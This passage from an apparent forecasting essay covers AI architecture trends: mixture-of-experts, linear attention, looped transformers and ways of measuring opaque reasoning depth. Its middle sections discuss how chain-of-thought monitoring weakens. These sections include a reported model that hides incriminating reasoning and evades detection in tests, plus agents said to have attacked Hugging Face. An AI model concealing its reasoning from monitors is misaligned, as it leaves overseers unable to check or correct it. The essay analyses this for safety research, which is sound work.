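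Suppose a design has a 70% chance of working, would save $100 million a year in serving costs if it does, and costs $60 million to adopt either way. If the model will be in use for one year, the expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 60, or $10 million. If switching also delays the release at a cost of $20 million, the developer expects to lose $10 million.

| Situation | Calculation ($ million) | Expected gain |
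|---|---|---|
| One year of use, no delay | 0.7 × 100 − 60 | +10 |
| One year of use, with delay | 0.7 × 100 − 60 − 20 | −10 |
| Two years of use, with delay | 0.7 × 200 − 60 − 20 | +60 |
| One year, with delay, after a rival has proved the design | 0.95 × 100 − 30 − 20 | +45 |

The last row has the same design as the second, but a rival's published success has raised its chance of working to 95% and halved the cost of adopting it. This changes the design from a bad investment to a good one, which may be why so many hybrids followed once Qwen and Kimi had used them in large models.

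Developers can also test a new design before committing to it. A perfectly reliable test that cost $5 million would turn the loss in the second row into an expected gain of 0.7 × (100 − 60 − 20) − 5, or $9 million, because the developer would keep the old design if the new one failed the test. MiniMax's experience with ordinary prompts shows that real tests are less reliable.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why developers can take years to adopt a better component. They also suggest checking how large the tested models were, how much a developer would have to replace, and whether a competitor has already risked adopting the component.

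### Hardware, lock-in and computing power

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them. Neural networks became widely successful only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

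Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so chip makers design for methods that already have a market. She describes capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard networks.

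*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware by creating demand for it. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, routing sends tokens back and forth between chips, which slowed training until DeepSeek wrote software to send them during other calculations. DeepSeek's report also includes a section of requests to chip makers.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how an early lead can become permanent. Buyers choose between technologies A and B, and each purchase adds an amount r to that technology's value for later buyers. If one group prefers A by an amount g, it will switch to B once B leads by more than g/r buyers. With g at 10 and r at 0.5, the group switches when B leads by more than 20 buyers. From then on everybody buys B, even if A would have served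 them better in the long run.

Buyers in the model arrive in random order, so chance decides which technology takes the lead. Nobody can forecast the winner at the start, even knowing every buyer's preferences, but the forecast becomes easy once one technology has a large lead. Economists still argue about how often an inferior technology has won this way.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more optimistically in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, whether a method keeps improving as computing gets cheaper matters more in the long run than whether it fits today's chips.

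### Could anyone have used these theories beforehand?

One objection to these theories is that they can explain any winner afterwards. If text diffusion had taken over, people would now say that it suited parallel chips, that an early lead had grown, or that it made good use of computing power. The objection has force because people can draw opposite forecasts from the same theory. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) uses the hardware lottery to suggest that text diffusion may be neglected for lack of efficient hardware, while Google's account of idle arithmetic units implies that existing chips suit it very well when they serve one user.

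The fairest way to check the theories is to compare what each would have implied at a fixed date, such as the end of 2022. By then, researchers had published versions of all three components, but most of the well-known open language models were still dense transformers with full attention.

| | Mixture-of-experts | Cheaper attention | Text diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware lottery | Slow adoption, because routing moves data between chips | Success only for versions that run as large matrix multiplications | Success, because it does more work in parallel |
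| Lock-in | Adoption, because it replaces one part of each layer | Hybrids before any full replacement | No displacement, because it changes both training and generation |
| Sutton's argument | Adoption, because it lets a model learn more for the same computing power | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outcome by late 2026 | Standard in large open models | In about a quarter of the year's listed models, always alongside attention | A niche in fast, low-cost uses |

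The hardware lottery has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. It fits the slow start of mixture-of-experts and the spread of linear attention in versions that engineers had reworked into matrix multiplications. But the simplest reading of it was wrong about diffusion, because the number of users sharing a chip mattered as much as the chip. Sutton's argument gives one clear forecast, which was right. It could support either side on attention, since full attention makes use of more computing power, while a version that needs less leaves more for everything else.

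Lock-in fits all three outcomes, but its row deserves some suspicion because anyone who fills it in now already knows what happened. Arthur's model also contains nothing about replacing one part of a layer. That prediction depends on adding switching costs to the model, and a forecaster with a different idea of what is hard to switch might have filled in the row differently. In early 2017 the same reasoning would have favoured recurrent networks, which had the lead, the software and the trained researchers. The reply that models were small then and switching was easy is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that the sceptic complains about.

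Forecasters could reduce this freedom by recording switching costs before they know the result, for example by listing which parts of the training and serving software a design would replace. Text diffusion is now a test case for switching costs. Google converted Gemma 4 with less than a tenth of its original training budget, and the new model can still generate text in the ordinary way. If high switching costs were the main obstacle to diffusion, it should now spread quickly. If it remains niche, its lower quality and the economics of busy data centres are better explanations.

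## Recurrent depth and reasoning that cannot be read

A model with hybrid attention or hundreds of experts still does its long reasoning in text. Some forecasters expected a bigger change, in which leading models would switch to latent reasoning, where a model carries its thoughts over many steps as internal numbers. The best-known such forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

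### A forecast for March 2027

In "AI 2027", a fictional American company switches in March 2027 to a model that no longer depends on text to carry its reasoning from one step to the next. As the model moves to the next token, it passes the internal state from its last layers back to its first layers, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors called "neuralese". They thought real companies had not adopted the method because it would make pretraining inefficient. They expected the benefits to outweigh that inefficiency by about April 2027, as the techniques improved and post-training took a larger share of total training.

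They expected the switch mainly because text loses information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a list compiled later in 2025, quotes their estimate. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number in the 16-bit format used for training. The internal state behind that token is a list of thousands of such numbers. A list of 5,000 holds 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as the token.

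A transformer loses less than the ratio suggests. Much of the state may be redundant, and later tokens can still attend to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in each layer. Information has to go through text only when it passes from a late layer back to an early one. Text therefore limits how many steps of unwritten reasoning a model can chain together more than it limits how much the model remembers.

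A scenario describes one path but not its probability. A thinly traded Manifold market estimated when at least one leading reasoning model would use latent reasoning. In a copy from December 2025, the probabilities were 22% by July 2026, 38% by January 2027 and 87% by 2030. Given those figures, if no such model appeared by July, the chance of one appearing in the rest of 2026 would be (38 − 22) / (100 − 22), or 21%. A few traders can move such a market, so the exact figures mean little, but more than half of the 87% was for dates between January 2027 and 2030.

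A second market, run by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, was on whether early transformative AI systems would reason primarily in text. It stood at 47% when the list of thirteen arguments appeared. The two markets are compatible, because one company could adopt latent reasoning while most important systems still reasoned in text.

### Parallel training against later training

Parallel training is the strongest of the seven listed arguments against a switch. During pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can process all the tokens of an 8,000-token document at once. If each token's computation depends on the finished internal state of the token before it, the network has to work through the document in 8,000 consecutive steps. Linear attention avoids this because its update is simple enough for engineers to regroup the sums and compute them in parallel. Latent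 reasoning requires more complex updates, which can't be regrouped this way.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts one token at a time anyway, so most of the disadvantage disappears. The best argument on the other side is therefore that a growing share of computing power goes to training after pretraining. According to the list, developers until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for everything after it, while the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply equal amounts.

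Suppose latent reasoning made pretraining ten times as expensive and left the cost of later training unchanged. With the old 100-to-1 split between pretraining and later training, the total cost would be 9.9 times as high. With an equal split it would be 5.5 times as high, which is still far too expensive to be worthwhile. The growth of reinforcement learning therefore mostly helps a developer who pretrains an ordinary transformer and converts it afterwards. Researchers at Meta tried such a conversion in 2024 with COCONUT, but its benchmark scores were unimpressive and nobody had scaled it up by the time of the list.

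Pretraining also makes conversion harder. The data contain a vast amount of reasoning written in words and none written in internal numbers, so a converted model starts out better at reasoning in words. Readable reasoning has commercial value too, since developers use it to find faults and detect misuse. Greater depth also makes each batch of data take longer to process, and because training runs rarely last longer than six months, a deeper network trains on fewer batches.

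Supporters reply that latent reasoning is strictly more powerful in the limit, because a model that has it can still write text whenever text works better. That is true of an ideal system, but it doesn't help predict when developers will adopt latent reasoning. The list's writer had no confident opinion in the end, but thought it slightly more likely than the markets did that transformers reasoning in text would last. The argument about parallel training was the most useful for forecasting because it depends on something measurable, the share of computing power spent after pretraining. However, it only rules out passing the internal state from one token to the next, and a network can instead repeat its work on the same token.

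### How a looped transformer works

Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. A token enters as a list of numbers and passes through 22 blocks, each with its own weights and made up of attention and a feedforward network. An ordinary transformer would then predict the next token, but Nanbeige first sends the result through the same 22 blocks again. The token therefore passes through 44 blocks, although the model stores weights for only 22.

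Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but saves little else. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new blocks would. Each pass also produces different keys and values, which the model must store separately. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing them between the passes, which halved their storage but made the model worse. A third pass brought a small gain that didn't justify the slower and less stable training.

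The objection about parallel training hardly applies to looping. All the tokens of a document can go through the first pass together and then through the second pass together, so training needs twice as many consecutive steps, not thousands of times as many. Looping is a small change to the transformer, and developers adopted it without giving up parallel training. The 2025 list had taken the failure of other small changes as a sign that latent reasoning would need a drastically different architecture.

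Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a much more heavily looped model, Huginn, for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Each token passes through two opening blocks, then repeatedly through four shared blocks, and then through two closing blocks. Every loop takes both the previous loop's result and the output of the opening blocks, so the original input stays available.

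Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32. To limit computation, they adjusted the weights using only the last few loops of each pass. Once trained, Huginn can run with 8, 32 or 64 loops, or stop early on a token when another loop barely changes the prediction. Scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in mathematics and programming kept improving with more. Looping only adds computation before each token, so Huginn can still write a chain of thought.

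Another study that Raschka describes helps explain this pattern. Its researchers tested memory and reasoning separately and found that looping barely changed how much information a model stored but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. Repeating the same weights lets a model do more computation with the information it has stored, but doesn't increase how much it can store.

Larger models have since used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post by the writer of the thirteen arguments, includes a literature summary by the AI model Claude Fable. Ouro, from ByteDance, uses four loops. Loopie, the largest looped model in the summary, uses two loops and about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token. In one experiment, a plain looped transformer with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops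 and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version could be trained with up to twelve.

Running a model's layers twice seems to be worthwhile. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study also covered by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same key-value storage. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, which would save $68 million to $180 million on a $1 billion training run. A forecaster in September 2026 therefore had good reason to expect leading models to use looping, but much less reason to expect dozens of loops.

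### Counting unwritten steps

The number of loops is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing, because loops differ in length. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a better measure in 2026, opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

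A simple version counts large operations such as matrix multiplications. The 2025 list does this for Qwen3-235B, an ordinary transformer. Each of its 94 layers has three such operations in attention and two in the feedforward network, so the depth is 94 × 5, or 470. Writing a token ends the chain, and the next token starts a new one, so the depth stays at 470 however long the model reasons in text.

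The same arithmetic gives rough figures for looped models. The table counts five operations for every block a token passes through.

| Model | Blocks passed per token | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, 2 loops | 22 × 2 = 44 | 220 |
| Qwen3-235B, no looping | 94 | 470 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 | 660 |
| Ouro, 4 loops | 48 × 4 = 192 | 960 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 | 1,300 |

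Ouro with four loops is deeper than Huginn with 32 loops, and the looped Nanbeige is shallower than a large ordinary transformer. A rule that banned looping would therefore prohibit a shallower model while allowing a deeper one.

For his market, Roger decided that a model no longer reasons primarily in text once it performs 100,000 consecutive operations without passing through a human-readable form. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the threshold would allow 250 passes through a network that size for every written token. The list of thirteen arguments used a stricter limit of 10,000 operations, or 25 such passes. Every model in the table is far below both limits.

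Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, considers such generous limits worthless, and regards even a limit of a few hundred layers between tokens as a "fake bound". Specialists in circuit complexity, which studies what networks of simple operations can compute, told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

Experiments on reasoning without text give some support to his concern. Researchers measure the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing any reasoning, based on how long they would take a person. The post reports that a 1.3-fold increase in layers went with a doubling of this length. If the pattern held, twice as many layers would raise it by 2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3), or about six times. The post's writer, who worked on those experiments, is not very confident in the 1.3 and expects extra loops to help less than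 extra layers, because they reuse the same weights. The post also quotes a more reassuring rough estimate that doubling a model's ability to get past monitors in one standard test would take six to eight times as many layers.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has worked out a more exact version of the measure. It breaks a network down into tiny steps that each combine two 32-bit numbers. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly

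layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where the width is the length of the list that represents a token, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 94 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 94 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 7,708. Doubling the length of the text adds only 94. Repeating the whole network k times multiplies the depth by k.

Redwood found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000 on this scale. That figure can't be compared directly with Roger's 100,000, because he counts whole matrix multiplications and Redwood counts the small steps inside them. A depth limit therefore needs to specify which operations count.

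Redwood's measure also groups designs differently from the label "transformer". A model that reasoned for 1,000 steps in the style of COCONUT would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Linear attention adds a moderate amount of depth. Text diffusion adds little if only tokens pass from one step to the next, but Redwood puts Google's DiffusionGemma among the much deeper designs because it also passes internal numbers between steps.

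The measure doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the written text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's measured depth wouldn't change. Redwood accepted this so that a company could calculate the figure from a design before paying to train the model.

### The Astra case

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique called recurrent depth had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to the post on Astra's architecture, the article compared the technique to that of Geiping and colleagues and reported that OpenAI was limiting how much it used the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

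Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), Kahn reported that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn also cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

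Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but attributed this to causes other than changes in architecture. He also promised more details.

His statement removed the worst fear, that Astra might carry out thousands of unwritten steps between tokens, but it didn't settle whether the model is looped. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. Kahn's report comes closer to confirmation. According to him, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used the looped design. The post on Astra's architecture gives a guess of three or four loops.

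OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the contents of its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

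OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags relied partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Critics linked the measured decline to the reported looping, but Astra differs from Sol in many ways, and Raschka suspects that the main cause is shorter reasoning. Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect from a more capable model that makes fewer false starts. He compares this with the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger Sol. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone has strong concerns about Sol because of this. In a shorter note, he adds that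 extra loops, like extra layers, perform calculations before the next token and don't by themselves suppress written reasoning.

This is a good argument against treating loops as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show they are harmless. If a deeper model can do in one token what used to take ten, some of its reasoning can no longer be read, whether the depth comes from loops or from layers. Redwood judged the cause unclear but found the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

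In November, OpenAI published the monitoring results that Pachocki had promised in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote. The paper studied two indirect signs of how easy a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control what it writes. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity in the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

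Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pretraining aims to lower it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down. This suggests that readable reasoning would become less complete even if every company kept its current architecture.

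So Pachocki was right that monitoring would get harder even without a change in design, and his critics were right that design can make it worse. How much of Astra's decline came from its design is still unknown. The cleanest test would compare a looped and a non-looped model trained the same way on the same data, but nobody has published such a comparison for Astra. The smaller looped models that Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested were not systematically harder to monitor, but they were far less capable than Astra.

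Astra is not an isolated case. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One company's architecture would be unlikely to explain such a broad decline.

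### What had come true by December 2026

Several of the claims about Astra are firmer than others.

| Claim | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | Reported by The Information, not officially confirmed |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by OpenAI's chief scientist |
| OpenAI limits looping to keep reasoning readable | Reported by The Information, and attributed by Kahn to OpenAI researchers |
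| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Looping caused the decline | Disputed |
| Astra could run with many more loops | Unknown |

The main prediction of AI 2027, a model that passes a rich internal state from one token to the next, had not come true, and its date had not yet arrived. The reported design repeats layers within a token, but between tokens it passes only what an ordinary transformer does. The "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026 is closer to the prediction because it mixes the previous token's final internal state into the input for the next. Raschka describes a version with 1 billion parameters that wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, although its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions.

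Astra is also well below Roger's threshold. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but if it were 500 operations, Astra's would be at most 1,000, which is a hundredth of Roger's threshold and a tenth of the stricter one. If any extra looping counted as latent reasoning, Astra would be a success for the forecast, assuming the report is accurate. But that looser definition would also include Nanbeige, which has less room for unwritten reasoning than an ordinary large model.

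The forecast was more accurate about companies' incentives. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected companies to give up readable reasoning for performance once the gain was large enough, and Astra's developers accepted some loss of monitorability in a more capable model. The scenario was also a useful warning, because it led people to look for this change before it arrived. For a safety researcher, though, "text or latent" now looks like the wrong way to divide up possible designs. It would be better to assign probabilities to ranges of depth, such as up to twice GPT-4's, two to twenty times, and more than twenty times, and to test monitors at several points along that scale.

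### Competition against restraint

The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside groups, asked developers only to consider monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki was a co-author. A company that considered the effect on monitorability and went ahead anyway would have complied, so Adler's "red line" was an informal expectation, not a written rule.

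The reported limit on looping might show that restraint works, but developers would have an economic reason to stop at about the same point anyway. Nanbeige and Loopie also use only two passes, in Nanbeige's case because its developers found that more were not worth the cost. A company gives up almost nothing by forgoing extra loops while they bring so little benefit. Restraint would be better tested if someone found a way to make many more loops, such as twenty, worth the cost.

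Greenblatt's main worry was that OpenAI might not need a new model to reach greater depth. Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that is currently set low. If Astra made four passes for a total depth of 1,000, forty passes would bring it to 10,000, the stricter threshold on the 2025 list. An ordinary transformer can't be deepened this way, because adding depth requires new layers and more training.

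Whether Astra's depth can be usefully adjusted after training depends on how OpenAI trained it. Huginn could use 64 loops despite rarely running that many in training, but its developers had trained it with a varying number. In the experiments with smaller models, performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. Greenblatt therefore asked whether a little further training would let Astra make good use of more loops, and whether the new architecture makes it especially cheap to increase depth in later models. OpenAI could answer both questions without publishing the design.

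Competition also affects how far developers take recurrent depth. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was unsure that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared what would happen if developers greatly increased the number of loops. 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques. Pachocki worried that "confused reporting" would start a race. Secrecy can lead competitors to believe wrongly that OpenAI has gained a large advantage from deep latent reasoning, which gives them a reason to try it themselves even if OpenAI has been cautious.

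A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies regularly publish the approximate depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. These would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it becomes a product. An outside group would verify the figures, perhaps by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements, without having to see the architecture. Companies could also state the depth as a multiple of an open model's, which would reveal even less.

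Redwood also asked companies to share their evidence on how easy these models are to monitor, for example every six months, and to let outside experts check that evidence and run their own tests. Finally, it proposed that companies publish a policy explaining which designs they regard as risky, what test results would persuade them that such a design is safe, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

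Depth reports would miss some dangers. Redwood concedes that agents could exchange internal numbers while adding little to the measured depth, so it also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. It suggests another check that doesn't rely on depth. If a new method improves a model's unwritten reasoning far more than its overall ability would usually predict, something has changed that overseers should know about. That check would have been informative for Astra, where outsiders could see that monitorability had declined but not why.

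The proposal is voluntary, and a company that expects to gain from deeper models has the least reason to accept it. OpenAI still describes readable reasoning as a core research goal, but it has also begun to prepare for the loss of readable reasoning. The system card calls for ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought, and a job advertisement quoted in the post on Astra's architecture mentions "potential losses" of monitorability. *astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purpose OpenAI now uses it for.

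Redwood suggests that companies disclose roughly what fraction of their research computing power and staff they devote to architectures with more room for latent reasoning. This is a small part of its proposal, but it may be the most useful part for forecasters. Outsiders had six to nine months' notice of hybrid attention because Chinese companies published their side models. Closed laboratories publish no such prototypes, and the first public sign of Astra's design came two days before its release.

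## Current bets on a different paradigm

Outsiders learned of Astra's reported design two days before OpenAI released the model. Several new companies, by contrast, have announced how they think AI should work before they have much to sell. Well-known researchers lead most of these companies and doubt that larger language models trained with current methods will be enough. Each company is in effect a funded forecast of AI design, though without a stated probability.

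### World models that leave out detail

A world model predicts how a situation will develop and what an action will change. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build one at a new company, AMI. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's view that language models handle sequences of symbols well but that a child learns more about the world by watching it.

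LeCun's cake of 2016 left him with a problem, because networks that predict video frames tend to produce a blur. His answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which doesn't predict pixels. One network, the encoder, turns what a camera shows now (x) into a list of numbers, s(x), and does the same for what it shows later (y). A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and an action a, and tries to work out s(y). Training reduces the error

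‖predictor(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The encoder can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. But if it turned every image into the same list of numbers, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore have to add something that keeps the lists for different images apart. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal.

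LeCun considers this safer than a language model. In an interview that VentureBeat quotes, he said that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That makes the system safer only if people choose the goals well and the predictions are accurate. An overseer would also have to check plans made of internal numbers, with no chain of thought to read.

The results so far are modest. LeCun told Singapore's Economic Development Board that AMI's prototypes recognise when a video shows something impossible, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new work from his circle supported the JEPA training target but showed that current models are brittle. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found in September that world-model companies had said little about their products, and that even some of their partners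 didn't know exactly what the companies were planning.

World models could succeed without proving LeCun right. In September, the start-up World Labs released one that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, including the visible detail that JEPA skips. *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". JEPA is mainly a training method, and researchers often use transformers as its encoders. LeCun could therefore be right about training while transformers remained the leading architecture.

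### Experience without human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, wants to build AI without any human data. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Lightspeed, Sequoia, Nvidia, Google and a British government fund among the investors in his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent would learn everything from the consequences of its own actions. Silver and Sutton argued for learning from experience in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, saying that human data can't take AI much beyond what people already know.

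Ineffable faces the same obstacle as OpenAI's web agents, which failed because an untrained agent almost never earns a reward. Silver's Go programs avoided this problem by playing against themselves. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games however weak it is, so it always has both successes and failures to learn from. Most useful tasks have no such opponent, so Ineffable needs simulated worlds whose tasks get harder at the right pace. NVIDIA is helping it design the infrastructure to train agents in them.

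Today's safety findings would be hard to apply to a system like this. An agent trained without any text would lack the habit of reasoning in ordinary words and the understanding of human values that language models get from pretraining, unless it somehow learned them in its simulated world.

### Learning after release

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, thinks the most important gap is that models stop learning once their developers release them. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he resigned in January 2026, after seven years at OpenAI, because he felt the company no longer had room for basic research of this kind. His new lab, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms and architectures that it hopes will scale better than transformers.

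Tworek and his co-founder Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, explain their reasons in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article in Chinese. Tworek used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for AGI, which in 2024 he thought might arrive in 2025. Test scores rose as he expected, but the models' reliability in real work lagged. He attributes this to researchers writing the training tasks and the tests with the same skills in mind.

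A released model can currently take in new information in two ways. Users can put it in the text the model reads, but space is limited and the model loses the information when the session ends. Developers can also train the model further, which takes a lot of data and may overwrite older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants a third way, meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn. Let w be the part of the model that changes during use and e a new experience. The model applies

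w ← U_θ(w, e)

where U is an update rule and θ the settings that developers train before release. They choose θ so that the updated model does well on later tasks without getting worse at earlier ones.

Gated DeltaNet already does something similar on a small scale, because the model learns during training what to write into its table and what to erase. But the table normally starts empty for each new text. Developers might therefore reach continual learning by extending today's hybrids, and neither founder thinks they need to discard the transformer entirely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, also classes continual learning as an evolution of the present paradigm.

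By August, Core Automation was looking for up to $500 million, according to Axios (2026). Others have made smaller bets on the same idea. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Adaption Labs, co-founded by *The Hardware Lottery* author Sara Hooker, had raised a $50 million seed round. She told the magazine that, because of "saturation in the architecture", most laboratories wouldn't keep quadrupling the size of their models each year. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* describes a third company, whose agents would learn a specialism as they work.

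Continual learning would make safety tests go out of date, since a model that passed before release might behave differently after months of use. Core Automation could also reduce how much reasoning people can read. Anil thinks transformers perform too few consecutive steps before each token, and sees long chains of thought as a compute-intensive workaround.

### Brain-like algorithms

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects a larger break with today's methods. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that the human cortex runs a general learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge, while older parts of the brain steer it with built-in rewards. He expects someone to discover a comparable algorithm, and thinks a system based on it could overtake language models quickly and with little warning, using far less computing power.

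Byrnes studies how to make such a system safe and isn't trying to build one, so there is no funding round to show how much confidence investors have in his forecast. The nearest commercial equivalent is probably Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million to build AI that learns from much less data. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The company may replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

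The 2012 poll is a reason for caution. Its respondents also favoured lessons from the brain, but language models then succeeded using few of them. Byrnes could reply that language models haven't yet done everything a brain can.

The four bets would be easier to judge if their supporters said which results would change their minds. The following tests are suggestions, and no one has accepted them as resolution criteria.

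| Bet | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's world models | A robot trained with JEPA plans well in unfamiliar buildings, using far less data than its rivals | Systems that generate text or pixels do the same jobs as well |
| Silver and Sutton's learning from experience | An agent with no human data makes a useful discovery outside games | Ineffable starts from a pretrained model |
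| Continual learning | A released model improves at one customer's work for months, without retraining or losing old skills | Longer contexts, saved notes and frequent retraining satisfy customers |
| Byrnes's brain-like algorithms | A small model learns many kinds of task from scratch with about as much data as a person | Successors of today's language models run whole research programmes unaided |

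Some evidence already suggests that language models can go beyond what people know. Genewein and colleagues list recent mathematical results from such systems, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. These results don't show that the models can run a household robot or learn a new job, so they don't refute LeCun's and Tworek's more specific complaints.

### What money and hiring reveal

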